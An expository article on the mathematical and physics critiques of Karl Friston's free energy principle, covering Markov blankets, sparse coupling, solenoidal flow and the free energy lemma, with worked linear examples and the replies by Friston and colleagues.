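# Mathematical and physics critiques of the free energy principle, and Friston's replies

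## What the free energy principle claims and how it is derived

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about things that stay distinct from their surroundings, such as a cell, a brain or a whole organism. According to the principle, one can describe the inside of such a thing as inferring what lies outside it, in a statistical sense that does not imply awareness. Its internal state represents a probability distribution over outside conditions, and that distribution changes roughly according to Bayes' rule as signals arrive at the boundary.

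Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, first developed the principle as a theory of the brain. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, divide the principle's history into two phases. From 2006 Friston and his coauthors argued informally that a living system has to resist the drift towards disorder, and can do so by keeping a quantity called variational free energy low. From about 2013 they tried to derive the same conclusion from the general physics of noisy systems, and this derivation is the one the mathematical critics examined.

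The informal argument for the free energy principle is that a system that fails to minimise free energy cannot last. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, reversed the argument, claiming that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy and that this behaviour is "(almost) inevitable". Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, extended the claim to every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things.

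*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) applies the principle even to a mercury thermometer. It treats the temperature of the room as the outside, the height of the mercury column as the inside, and the temperature and volume of the mercury as the boundary between them. The mercury's motion can be described both as a response to heat and as an inference about the room's temperature.

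Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics and accept that no experiment could falsify it as a mathematical statement. Experiments can test the particular models that researchers build with it. The critics asked instead whether the principle's conclusion follows from its assumptions. Even if it does not, much applied work would be unaffected. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that their objections do not apply to models that assume from the outset that an agent minimises free energy.

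### Noisy motion and the steady state

The derivation starts from an equation of motion that physicists call a Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x lists every variable of the system and its surroundings. The flow f(x) is the predictable part of the motion, and ω is Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise that is independent of its past values and has covariance 2Γ. A larger Γ means stronger noise.

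Nobody can predict a single run of such a system, but the probability of finding it in each state changes in a lawful way. Friston assumes that these probabilities eventually stop changing. The distribution that remains is the steady-state density, p(x). The system itself keeps moving; only the share of time that it spends in each state stays fixed. Millidge and colleagues liken the density to a phenotype, the recognisable pattern of states that an organism keeps up while it lives. The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its steady-state probability,

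ℑ(x) = −ln p(x),

so common states have low surprisal and rare ones have high surprisal.

If a steady state exists, one can rewrite the flow in terms of surprisal:

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x)

The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The term −Γ∇ℑ therefore carries the system towards more probable states, at exactly the rate needed to offset the spreading caused by noise. The other term, Q∇ℑ, is the solenoidal flow. Because Q is antisymmetric (equal to minus its own transpose), this flow runs at right angles to the gradient and circulates along lines of equal probability. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path, with probability as the height.

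A small example shows why Q deserves attention. Take two variables that obey

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + cx₂ + ω₁
dx₂/dt = −x₂ − cx₁ + ω₂

with equally strong, independent noise on each. When c is zero, the system drifts straight back to the centre after every disturbance. When c is large, it spirals. Yet the steady-state density is the same round bell curve for every value of c. The long-run distribution alone does not fix the motion, and all the difference between the straight drift and the spiral sits in Q. Systems with solenoidal flow are out of equilibrium, as living things are, so a theory of life can hardly leave it out.

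This short form of the equation holds when Q and Γ are the same in every state. Friston and colleagues add a correction term for cases in which Q varies.

### Who influences whom, and who is independent of whom

Friston next divides the variables into four groups. In his example of a cell they work out as follows.

| Group | In a cell | Groups that may influence it directly |
|---|---|---|
| External states (η) | The cell's surroundings | η, s, a |
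| Sensory states (s) | The surface of the membrane | η, s, a |
| Active states (a) | Protein filaments beneath the membrane | s, a, μ |
| Internal states (μ) | The contents of the cell | s, a, μ |

The last column describes sparse coupling. Internal and external states have no direct influence on each other, external states do not act directly on active ones, and internal states do not act directly on sensory ones. All traffic between inside and outside passes through the sensory and active states, which together make up the blanket states, b. (The 2022 restatement reserves the term "sparse coupling" for a stricter condition.)

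A Markov blanket is something else. The term comes from the study of Bayesian networks, and it concerns probabilities:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

A Markov blanket means that once the blanket states are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. Sparse coupling describes which states directly influence which from moment to moment, while the Markov blanket describes which correlations remain in the long run. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, compare this difference to the one neuroscientists draw between anatomical connectivity, the wiring between brain regions, and functional connectivity, the correlation between their activities.

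Two matrices make the distinction exact. The Jacobian J collects the rates at which each component of the flow changes with each variable, so a zero in J means that one variable has no direct influence on another. The Hessian H collects the second derivatives of surprisal, and a zero there means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. With constant Q and Γ, differentiating the formula for the flow gives

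J = (Q − Γ)H.

Q stands between the two matrices, so what a zero in one implies for the other depends on the solenoidal flow.

Writers on the principle have not always distinguished the pattern of influences from statistical independence. In 2013 Friston presented the pattern of influences as the formal expression of the blanket, while Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, define the blanket by statistical independence. Biehl and colleagues treat the two as separate conditions, and they first dispute whether one implies the other.

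### Free energy and the appearance of inference

Inference requires a belief, and in this theory a belief is a probability distribution. The variational density q(η) is the distribution over external states that the internal states are said to encode. To measure how far it lies from the true conditional density, the derivation uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL[q ‖ p] = ∫ q(η) ln [q(η) / p(η | s, a, μ)] dη

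The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Variational free energy adds it to the surprisal of the system's own states:

F(s, a, μ) = ℑ(s, a, μ) + KL[q ‖ p]

Some versions, including Parr and colleagues', use the surprisal of the blanket states alone. Either way, F is never less than surprisal, and it equals surprisal when the belief is exactly right.

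Suppose the outside can only be warm or cold, the system is in a state with probability 0.1, and in this state the true chance of warmth is 80%. The surprisal is about 2.3. A belief that puts the chance at 50% adds a divergence of about 0.2, so F is about 2.5. Correcting the belief to 80% lowers F to about 2.3, the lowest value possible in that state. Only a move to a more probable state can reduce F further.

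Statisticians minimise F because computing surprisal directly means summing over every possible external state, which is usually infeasible, whereas F is often manageable. Minimising F in this way is called variational Bayesian inference. The word "energy" comes from the form of the expression, an average energy minus an entropy. Friston and colleagues caution that this is not the free energy of thermodynamics, because the entropy is that of the belief about external states, not of the internal states themselves.

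Under sparse coupling, the motion of the internal states does not depend on the external states. Yet, as Friston noticed, the formula for the flow expresses that motion through the gradient of a density that covers all four groups of states, including the external ones. He wrote that the internal states behave "as if they know where they are in the space of external ...".

His way out is to average over the external states, holding the other three groups fixed. The averaging leaves the internal flow as it was, since that flow never depended on η. On the other side of the equation it removes η from the density:

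∫ p(η | s, a, μ) ∂/∂μ ln p(η, s, a, μ) dη = ∂/∂μ ln p(s, a, μ)

If Q has no entries that link different groups, which the 2013 paper takes for granted, this gives

internal flow = (Q − Γ) ∂ℑ(s, a, μ)/∂μ

where Q and Γ now stand for the parts that concern internal states. An equation of the same form holds for the active states.

The last step, which Friston calls the free energy lemma, replaces ℑ with F in both equations. This leaves the equations unchanged if the KL divergence does not vary with the internal and active states, because its gradients are then zero. Internal states then move as the parameters of a variational inference algorithm would, and active states appear to steer the system towards its familiar, low-surprisal conditions. Friston interprets the internal motion as perception and the active motion as action.

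### Three links in the argument

Stripped of detail, the derivation rests on three links, each of which has drawn its own objections.

One step in the derivation goes from sparse coupling, a property of the equations of motion that limits which variables directly influence each other, to a Markov blanket, a conditional independence in the steady-state density. Friston's picture of a cell membrane makes this step look natural, since a wall that blocks direct contact also seems to screen off information.

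Another step goes from independence to belief. Given a blanket, the internal states are supposed to encode a distribution over external states that matches, or at least approximates, the true conditional distribution. In the 2013 version, the internal states themselves encode it. In later versions, the most likely (or average) internal state for a given blanket state does, which Biehl and colleagues regard as a different proposal.

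The remaining step, from average flow to behaviour, became prominent in the later versions. The conditional average flow is a variable's rate of change averaged over every occasion on which the blanket is in a particular state. The free energy gradient describes this average. Parr and colleagues then write the rate of change of the most likely internal state as a descent on free energy. This is a claim about how that state moves through time, and Aguilera and colleagues question whether an average over many separate occasions can support it.

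### Why the critics chose linear systems

Both groups of critics test these links on linear systems with Gaussian noise, known as Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes. With the variables measured from their long-run means, such a system obeys

dx/dt = Jx + ω

where J is now a fixed table of numbers. If the system is stable, its steady-state density is exactly Gaussian, and its covariance matrix Σ solves

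JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0.

The rest follows by matrix algebra. H is the inverse of Σ, and Q equals Γ + JΣ. One can write down a J with zeros wherever sparse coupling requires them, compute H, and check whether the entries linking internal and external states are also zero. The same calculation gives the conditional densities and the conditional average flows. No step requires an approximation, so a defender cannot attribute the result to one.

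Simple examples also suffice because a claim about all systems of some kind fails if a single one violates it, and the simplest violation is the easiest to check. Biehl and colleagues build such counterexamples, some with only four variables, one for each group. Aguilera and colleagues also ask how common the required properties are. They assume that the variables affect one another only weakly, which lets them expand Σ, H and Q as series and see what each coupling contributes. They think assumptions that fail here are unlikely to hold in nonlinear systems, where the parts are more interdependent, but they leave that question to future work.

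### The exchange in order

Friston's 2013 paper came out in September of that year, and his monograph in June 2019. Parr, Da Costa and Friston published their more concise derivation online in December 2019, and most authors cite it as a 2020 paper.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai posted their critique as a preprint in January 2020, with a title that singled out "Life as we know it". Friston, Da Costa and Parr posted a preprint of their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), within about a month. *Entropy* published the critique in February 2021, as *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, and the reply in August. In the reply, Friston and colleagues called all of the observations interesting and some of them correct, but held that none defeats the principle.

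Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley posted their preprint in 2021 and published the article in *Physics of Life Reviews* in March 2022. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel responded to it in April 2022 with *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. Friston and six coauthors had posted their restatement of the principle in January 2022, and its journal version appeared in 2023. Da Costa, who coauthored both the 2021 reply and the restatement, recalled in his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), that when he first worked with Friston the principle was a physicist's intuition without rigorous mathematical foundations.

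The two sides were in contact throughout. Biehl and colleagues thank Friston and Parr for comments on an earlier draft, and Aguilera and colleagues thank Friston, Da Costa and Parr. The restatement credits Millidge, one of the critics, with pointing out that Noether's theorem, which links conservation laws in physics to symmetries, is a better analogy for the free energy principle than least action.

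## Whether limited influence produces a Markov blanket

Neither sparse coupling nor a Markov blanket guarantees the other. Biehl and colleagues call this Observation 1 and prove each direction with a four-variable linear system.

### A counterexample in four variables

The system for the first half has independent noise on each variable, with Γ equal to the identity matrix:

dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + ω₁
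ds/dt = −⅔η − s − ⅔a + ω₂
da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ + ω₃
dμ/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ + ω₄

The internal state μ does not appear in the first two equations, and the external state η does not appear in the last two. Sparse coupling therefore holds exactly, and every influence that it permits has the same strength. Solving for the steady state gives the inverse covariance matrix H. Multiplied by 255, its entries are as follows. (The matrix printed in the paper has sign slips; these values come from the paper's formula for the density.)

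| | η | s | a | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 236 | 127 | 93 | −36 |
| s | 127 | 274 | 206 | 93 |
| a | 93 | 206 | 274 | 127 |
| μ | −36 | 93 | 127 | 236 |

A Markov blanket requires the entry in the external row and internal column to be zero. Here it is −36/255, about −0.141, which leaves a correlation of 36/236, about 0.15, between external and internal states once the blanket states are known. This dependence is weak, since learning the internal state would remove only about 2% of the remaining variance in the external state. But it is not specific to the value ⅔. When Biehl and colleagues vary some of the couplings and hold the rest fixed, the entry is zero only at isolated values.

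The sensory state influences both the external and the internal state, and each still reflects the sensory state's recent past. The sensory state's present value does not reveal that past, so the external and internal states remain correlated even when that value is known.

To show the other half of Observation 1, Biehl and colleagues set the influences that sparse coupling allows to −½ and add a direct influence of about −0.08 wherever it rules one out. They choose this value to make the external–internal entry of H exactly zero. The internal and external states then influence each other directly but are still independent given the blanket.

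### What solenoidal flow contributes

The relation J = (Q − Γ)H explains why the two properties come apart. Take just an active and an external variable, with couplings that Biehl and colleagues use for a different objection:

dη/dt = −η + ½a + ω₁
da/dt = −a + ω₂

The active state pushes the external state, which does not push back. In this system the off-diagonal entry of H is −4/17 and the entry of Q that links the external to the active state is ¼. Each influence is then the sum of a part from −ΓH and a part from QH:

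influence of a on η: 4/17 + 9/34 = ½
influence of η on a: 4/17 − 4/17 = 0

H is symmetric, so with equal noise the part of the influence from −ΓH is the same in both directions. Q is antisymmetric, so its part has opposite signs in the two directions. Here it adds to the −ΓH part in one direction and cancels it in the other. A one-way influence between two such variables therefore requires solenoidal coupling.

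Friston's picture of an agent contains two one-way influences that matter a great deal: sensory states act on internal states, and active states act on external states. Parr and colleagues assumed in 2019 that Q has no entries linking any of the four groups. In that case, as Biehl and colleagues point out in Observation 3, both influences disappear. Internal states may not act on sensory states, so sensory states cannot act directly on internal ones either, and the same reasoning removes the direct effect of active states on the outside. What remains is a chain,

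η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ,

in which signals from outside reach the interior only by way of the active states. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still meaningful names for the two middle links.

Keeping the solenoidal entries causes a different problem. Friston's 2013 formula for the internal flow uses only the gradient of surprisal with respect to the internal states. The system in Observation 2 has sparse coupling and an exact Markov blanket, but the formula is still wrong for it. Every pair of variables has solenoidal coupling, even the external and internal states (about 0.07 in size). The entry that links internal to sensory states is about 0.19, so the internal flow also depends on how surprisal changes with the sensory state. The more general formula in Friston's 2019 monograph keeps the coupling between active and internal states, but it also fails for this system.

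### How narrow the requirements are

The weak-coupling expansion by Aguilera and colleagues gives a sense of how common such failures are. It starts from J = −I + C, where C holds the couplings between variables. With unit noise and sparse coupling, the leading terms are

H_ημ ≈ −¼(C_ηs C_μsᵀ + C_ηa C_μaᵀ)
Q_ηa ≈ ½C_ηa

where C_ηs is the influence of sensory on external states, and so on. Each product in the first line joins two influences of the same blanket state, one on the outside and one on the inside. These are the correlated traces of the four-variable example.

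If every cross-coupling is 0.1, the external–internal entry of H is about −0.005, so the blanket condition very nearly holds. The solenoidal coupling between external and active states is about 0.05, half as large as the influence that produces it. Halving the couplings reduces the entry of H to a quarter of its value, but the solenoidal coupling only to half. Weak coupling is therefore a fair defence of the blanket as an approximation, but a much weaker defence of the assumption about solenoidal flow.

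Some arrangements come closer to a Markov blanket. In a loop where external states drive sensory states, sensory states drive internal states, internal states drive active states, and active states drive external states, no blanket state acts on both internal and external states, and the leading term in H_ημ vanishes. With stronger coupling, internal and external states again depend on each other given the blanket. When all couplings are symmetric, the blanket is exact at any coupling strength.

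Aguilera and colleagues found that removing the solenoidal coupling between groups requires making every remaining influence between groups symmetric and deleting the direct effects of sensory on internal states and of active on external states, which results in the chain again. Anything that keeps such a system out of equilibrium must then happen inside a group, since the exchange between agent and environment is balanced. Aguilera and colleagues regard this as a poor description of life, because organisms depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings to regulate matter and energy and to keep their interiors different from the outside.

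### The reply of 2021

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr agreed that neither condition implies the other. They restricted the principle to Markov blankets that emerge under sparse coupling, so both conditions must hold. They granted that early formulations had not made this explicit and that this made much of the critique understandable.

They also specified a form of the flow that is sufficient for a blanket. Solenoidal coupling may link external with sensory states, and active with internal states, but may not link states from different pairs. Given all the other states, active states must be independent of external states, and sensory states must be independent of internal states. Their examples of the permitted coupling are an eardrum responding to vibrations and the pacemaker circuits that drive breathing.

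This form is not limited to a chain, because active states can again act directly on external states. In a linear system with one variable per group and unit noise, however, the strength of that action must equal Q_ηs × H_sa. If no single influence between variables exceeds 0.1, each factor is at most about 0.1 and their product at most about 0.01. Weakly coupled linear systems can therefore have the direct influences that make an agent more than a chain, but those influences are very weak. The form also requires sensory and active states to influence each other equally strongly.

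The system behind Observation 2 does not have this form, because its sensory and active states are independent of each other given the rest. Friston, Da Costa and Parr therefore call it a counterexample to the form, not to the principle. But the system meets both conditions to which they had restricted the principle, so the restriction on solenoidal coupling is a third assumption that does not follow from the other two.

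### A definition that rules out cancellation

The 2023 restatement approaches the matter through the meaning of "sparse coupling". In a linear system, the influence of a variable v on a variable u is a sum over all variables i:

J_uv = Σᵢ (Q − Γ)_ui H_iv

In the usual sense, there is no coupling from v to u when this sum is zero. Friston and colleagues instead require each term to be zero, and they say in a footnote that this excludes "edge cases" in which non-zero terms cancel. One term is the noise strength of u multiplied by H_uv. Noise strength is positive, so H_uv must be zero, which makes u and v conditionally independent. The implication that Biehl and colleagues disproved now holds, but only because the definition itself requires H_uv to be zero.

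The four-variable counterexample is such a case. Its zero influence of internal on external states consists of three terms:

−Γ_η H_ημ + Q_ηs H_sμ + Q_ηa H_aμ = 0.141 + 0.046 − 0.187 = 0

The system is not sparsely coupled by the 2023 definition, although neither side appears in the other's equation of motion, so the new definition avoids the counterexample. Whether the drawbacks of this definition are acceptable depends on how unusual cancellation is, and the phrase "edge case" suggests that it hardly ever happens.

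Aguilera and colleagues' expansion implies the opposite for linear systems. If v acts weakly on u with strength c, and u does not act back, then to leading order, with unit noise, the influence of u on v is c/2 − c/2, which is zero. In the two-variable system above, the terms cancel exactly, at 4/17 each. So one-way influence in a weakly coupled linear system ordinarily arises through cancellation. A definition that excludes such cancellation excludes most of the directed systems people would naturally write down, and the systems that remain have to satisfy balances like those of the 2021 form.

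### The appeal to large systems

The defenders' main remaining argument for the blanket at steady state is that small examples mislead. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, a commentary on Aguilera and colleagues' article by two coauthors of the restatement, first derive an exact test. If internal states do not act on external ones, a linear system has a blanket if and only if

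Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0,

where the sum runs over all variables except the external ones. In the four-variable example it comes to 0.046 − 0.187, which is not zero. Heins and Da Costa report "general agreement" with the critics that influence and conditional independence have no straightforward relationship.

They then argue that the test may be easy to pass in large systems. Each sum is the product of a row of Q and a column of H. If interactions are local, most entries of both are zero. Two such lists seldom have non-zero entries in the same places, and overlap becomes rarer as the lists get longer. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes from this line of work that Markov blankets are rare or hard to construct in small systems but ubiquitous in suitably large ones, which include most physical systems. It uses the name "sparse coupling conjecture" for the claim that all sufficiently large, sparsely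 coupled random systems have a Markov blanket.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a zero in H is itself a conditional independence, so assuming that H is mostly zeros assumes much of what the argument is supposed to show. Second, in a system with local interactions, the non-zero entries would cluster among neighbours at the boundary, where an overlap is most likely and matters most, rather than fall at random. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that the answer depends on what one assumes about real systems, and leave it to future work to test whether realistic models meet the conditions.

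Friston objected in his commentary that linear systems are poor models of living things. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022), which Heins also coauthored, therefore examines two nonlinear systems. It measures conditional mutual information, the information that internal and external states still share once the blanket is known, which is zero only if there is a Markov blanket.

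One of the systems was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic motion. Friston, Heins and others had found a blanket in this pair after replacing its steady-state density with a Gaussian approximation. The 2022 study estimated the density itself from ten million simulated trajectories and found no blanket. The measure fell to nearly zero when the two systems were uncoupled, as it should.

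The other system was a nonequilibrium Ising model, a network of two-valued units that influence one another with random strengths. It had six units, few enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. Symmetric couplings gave a perfect blanket. With asymmetric couplings, conditional mutual information rose together with entropy production, a measure of how different the process looks when run backwards. The blanket therefore got worse as the system moved away from equilibrium, and living things are not at equilibrium. Both systems had only six variables, however, and Aguilera and colleagues call it speculation that high dimension would guarantee a blanket. Their results give less reason to expect nonlinearity to restore the blanket, but do not refute the conjecture about large systems.

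By 2025 one of the principle's proponents had taken a similar view of the steady state. Beck and Ramstead (2025) write in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that a blanket in the stationary distribution is "rarely realized", even in systems whose influences have the right structure. They rely on a different kind of blanket.

### Independence of whole paths

The restatement also contains this alternative. Friston and colleagues consider the whole path of the blanket states, meaning every value they take over an interval, rather than their values at one moment. If the paths of the sensory and active states are known, along with the initial states, then the paths of the external and internal states are independent.

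This follows from sparse coupling in its ordinary sense. Over each short step of time, the noise on each group is independent of the noise on the others, so the probability of the joint step is a product of four factors. The factors for the external and sensory states involve only η, s and a. The factors for the active and internal states involve only s, a and μ. Multiplying over all the steps gives

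p(whole path | initial states) = G(η path, b path) × K(μ path, b path)

No factor contains both η and μ, so the external and internal paths are independent given the blanket path. Friston and colleagues reach the same result by differentiating the action of a path, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Neither derivation requires a steady state, Q or H, or depends on whether terms cancel. Biehl and colleagues' four-variable system has this independence. Its external and internal states have a correlation of 0.15 given only the present values of s and a, but no correlation given the full history of s and a and the starting point.

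Beck and Ramstead explain the result by saying that a known blanket path acts as a known driving force on two separate subsystems. Their equations are looser than the four-group scheme, and too loose for the result to hold, because they let the flow of the blanket depend on external and internal states together. If a single blanket variable responded to the sum of an external and an internal state, an observer who knew its path would know roughly what the sum was, and could then learn about one state from the other. The result requires each blanket variable to respond directly to only one side, as the division into sensory and active states ensures.

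With that provision, path independence is a sound basis for defining the boundary of a "thing". Friston and colleagues treat it as the necessary and sufficient condition for something to be distinguishable from everything else. Beck and Ramstead use it in an algorithm that finds moving boundaries in data. They test the algorithm on examples such as a burning fuse, whose boundary travels along the material.

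But independence of paths is a different property from the one in the original derivation, which compares a belief with the density of external states given the system's state at the same instant. Independence of paths does not make internal and external states independent at that instant unless the relevant history is also known. It would fit better with a theory in which internal paths encode beliefs about external paths.

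## Whether internal states encode beliefs about the outside

Internal and external states can be correlated even when a Markov blanket separates them, because each can be correlated with the blanket. The free energy principle makes the stronger claim that internal states encode a probability distribution over external states, and that this distribution is right or nearly right. The objections to this claim apply even to systems whose blanket nobody disputes.

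### The free energy lemma

Friston's 2013 free energy lemma replaces surprisal with free energy in the equations for the internal and active flow. Its belief, q(η | μ), depends only on the internal state μ. The replacement is valid only if the KL divergence adds nothing to either gradient, so a proof needs a q for which the divergence has zero gradient with respect to both μ and the active state a, in every state of the system. Friston took the zero gradients to mean that the divergence was at its minimum and that q therefore equalled the true conditional density. The internal states would then "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

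Biehl and colleagues' Observation 4 is that no suitable q need exist, which they prove with a counterexample. The two-variable system in which an active state pushes an external one is enough to show what goes wrong. Given a, the external state has mean a/4 and variance 17/16. Add internal and sensory states that leave this pair alone, and let the belief have mean m(μ). The KL divergence then contains the term

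(8/17)(m(μ) − a/4)²,

whose slope in a is zero only where a = 4m(μ). The belief cannot follow a, because it depends only on μ, so no choice of q makes the slope vanish everywhere. The active flow in this system is −a, exactly what the surprisal gradient gives. Only the step from surprisal to free energy fails.

A short derivation, separate from Biehl and colleagues' counterexample, shows how rarely such a belief can be exact:

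1. With a Markov blanket, the true conditional density is p(η | b), which does not depend on μ.
2. The belief is q(η | μ), which does not depend on b.
3. Suppose that the two are equal everywhere and that every combination of b and μ is possible. Hold μ fixed and vary b. The belief stays the same, so p(η | b) must be the same for every b.
4. The external states are then independent of the blanket and, given the blanket condition, of the internal states too.

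An internal state that varies freely around its blanket can encode exactly the right belief about the outside only when there is nothing to learn about it.

Some systems do have a q that satisfies the lemma, but Biehl and colleagues' Observation 5 is that the divergence can still be arbitrarily large. A zero slope everywhere means only that the divergence is constant in μ and a, though a zero slope at one point may mark a minimum. In the chain η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ, for example, the true conditional density depends only on s. A belief that never changes therefore produces a divergence that varies with s but not with μ or a, so the lemma holds. It still holds if the fixed belief has the right spread but is centred ten standard deviations from the truth, which makes the divergence 50.

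In a linear chain, the lemma rules out the beliefs one would want, namely those in which the mean of the belief q depends on the internal state μ. If the mean varied with μ, the divergence would contain the product of that mean and s, and the derivative of this product with respect to μ cannot be zero for every s.

Observation 6 extends these problems to generalised coordinates, which describe a variable by its velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives as well as its position.

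### Beliefs carried by an average

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply that Biehl and colleagues tested the wrong variable, because they relied on the "heuristics" of the 2013 paper. In the newer theory the internal state at a given moment does not carry the belief. The expected internal state does:

μ̄(b) = average of μ over all occasions on which the blanket is in state b

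Every blanket state b has one expected internal state, μ̄(b), and one conditional density over external states, so the density can be called the belief that μ̄(b) encodes. The four-step derivation does not rule out this pairing, because μ̄(b) cannot change unless b does.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr then offer two interpretations. In the first, the belief is by definition the true conditional density, so the divergence is zero and the inference is exact, but the definition doesn't specify how internal states encode the belief. In the second, one chooses a form for the belief, usually a Gaussian whose mean depends on the expected internal state. This makes the encoding explicit, but the belief may differ from the true density, and the inference is only approximate.

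They call the possibility of an arbitrarily large divergence "unremarkable". If free energy exceeds surprisal by the same amount everywhere, the two have the same gradients, and the system moves in the same way whatever the size of the gap. They add that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They conclude that a system settling into a steady state does not necessarily minimise variational free energy, but that one can always interpret it as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

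The argument about constant gaps is correct, but it also supports Observation 5. If an accurate belief and a badly wrong one predict the same motion, the motion is not evidence that the system has the accurate one. Since the gap may vary by any amount, the term "approximating" sets no limit on the error.

Their thermometer example illustrates the change of variable. Given the temperature and volume of the mercury, the column has an expected height and the room has a distribution of likely temperatures. Pairing the two defines the belief. If the column sticks and stands a degree too high, the expected height still corresponds to the right distribution, but the actual height corresponds to a different one. Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that inference in this sense appears only on average. They compare it to how neuroscientists average a brain's response over many presentations of the same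 stimulus.

### What the actual internal state encodes

Biehl and colleagues had already objected that in this newer version, the expected internal state is a function of the blanket state, so anyone who knows the system's statistics and the current blanket state can compute it without examining the interior. This makes it unclear in what sense the internal states themselves encode anything.

By the data-processing inequality, no operation on a signal, noisy or not, can add information about the signal's source. When a system has a Markov blanket, its internal state is related to the outside only through the blanket state b, so it carries at most as much information about the outside as b does, and usually less.

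*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for measuring how much less in Gaussian steady states. The construction depends on a synchronisation map σ from the expected internal state to the expected external state, given the blanket state. This map exists if and only if any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. The belief encoded by an internal state μ is then a Gaussian with mean σ(μ) and the same variance as the true density of external states given the blanket state b. The belief equals that density exactly when μ equals μ̄(b), the expected internal state given b.

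One of their examples has one external, one blanket and one internal variable, with this inverse covariance matrix:

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| μ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Given b, the external and internal states both have mean −b/2 and variance ½, so σ(μ) is simply μ. From these values one can calculate how far different beliefs are from the true conditional density, averaged over the steady state:

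| Belief about the external state | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Centred on the expected internal state | 0 |
| Centred on 0 at all times | 0.25 |
| Centred on the actual internal state | 0.5 |

All three beliefs have variance ½. The belief that the actual internal state encodes is on average twice as far from the truth as a belief that never changes. The internal state does carry some information about the outside, since learning it removes a ninth of the external variance, while learning the blanket state removes a third. But an observer who saw only the internal state should estimate the external state as μ/3, not μ. The map σ works for the average internal state but overstates how much any single internal state reveals about the outside.

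The map is also easy to obtain. Da Costa and colleagues note that it exists with probability 1 if the couplings are random and there are at least as many internal as blanket variables. The internal states need no special organisation, because σ corrects for however they respond. A thermometer with the wrong scale, or one whose column falls as the room warms, encodes the temperature as well as any other once someone supplies the conversion. Friston and colleagues add in the 2023 restatement that one can swap the labels and describe external states as tracking internal ones. In that sense, the room also encodes beliefs about the thermometer. They describe the relationship as a form of synchrony, which is a more modest and accurate word than belief.

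The simulation in the 2021 reply, which models a cluster of macromolecules that exert forces on one another, has the same limitation. To find what the internal states encode, Friston, Da Costa and Parr selected the combinations of internal and external states that were most strongly correlated, then fitted a fifth-order polynomial that maps internal chemical states to external velocities. The fit shows that the internal states carry information about the external ones, but the researchers supplied the mapping.

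Later accounts have nevertheless kept this version. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes cognition under the principle as encoding the most probable external state through the synchronisation map. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) assigns the belief to the most likely internal state, given the sensory state. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), which studies simulated chemical patterns that copy themselves, treats a smooth map between the expected states as a separate requirement, alongside a steady state and a blanket.

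### Belief by definition

The 2023 restatement takes the exact interpretation. Friston and colleagues define the belief as

q(η) = p(η | s)

and let the most likely internal state for each sensory state stand for it. Only s appears because, under their stricter definition of sparse coupling, active and internal states add no information about the outside to what the sensory states give. The KL divergence is zero by construction and free energy equals surprisal. Observations 4 and 5 no longer apply, since no divergence remains.

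But the lemma now establishes much less about belief. The match between belief and truth was a conclusion drawn from the system's motion in 2013, but in 2023 it is a definition, so no motion could contradict it. Writing F instead of ℑ in the equations only renames the quantity.

The definition works only if the most likely internal state differs between sensory states that call for different beliefs. Friston and colleagues therefore require internal states and active states each to outnumber sensory states. They conclude that the principle applies straightforwardly only to "large particles with a nontrivial internal dynamics". The 2021 thermometer, which has one variable in each group, does not qualify. Whether a person qualifies depends on what counts as a state, since one human eye has around 100 million light receptors and the body has some 600 skeletal muscles. Having enough internal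 variables does not guarantee that the definition works, because even a thousand that all respond to the same sensory variable cannot distinguish sensory states that differ only in another sensory variable.

Friston and colleagues concede that the system they describe differs from variational inference in another way. A statistician who uses variational inference has fixed data, so the surprisal is fixed too, and free energy falls only because the belief improves. In their system, the belief is always right, and free energy falls only because the system moves to a more probable state. In the earlier example of warmth and cold, the statistician corrects a belief of 50% to 80%, while the system in the restatement starts at the correct 80%. Friston and colleagues ask whether calling the system's motion inference is "just teleological window-dressing".

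### The comparison with Bayesian filtering

Their answer is a formal link to Bayesian filtering. A Bayesian filter is an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of something hidden, such as the position of an aircraft, and corrects it as noisy measurements arrive. If internal states changed the way a filter's estimate does, "inference" would describe how they change as well as what they correlate with.

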